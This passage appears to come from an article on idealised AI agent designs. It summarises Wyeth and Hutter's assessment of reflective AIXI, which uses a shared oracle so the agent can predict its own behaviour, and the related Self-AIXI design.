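Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, an earlier design from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It gives the agent and the programs it considers access to the same oracle, which provides answers that no ordinary program could compute. The agent is then no harder to compute than the environments in its hypotheses, so it can correctly predict its own behavior. A related design, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead. Reflective AIXI still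 has unlimited time to compute, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.
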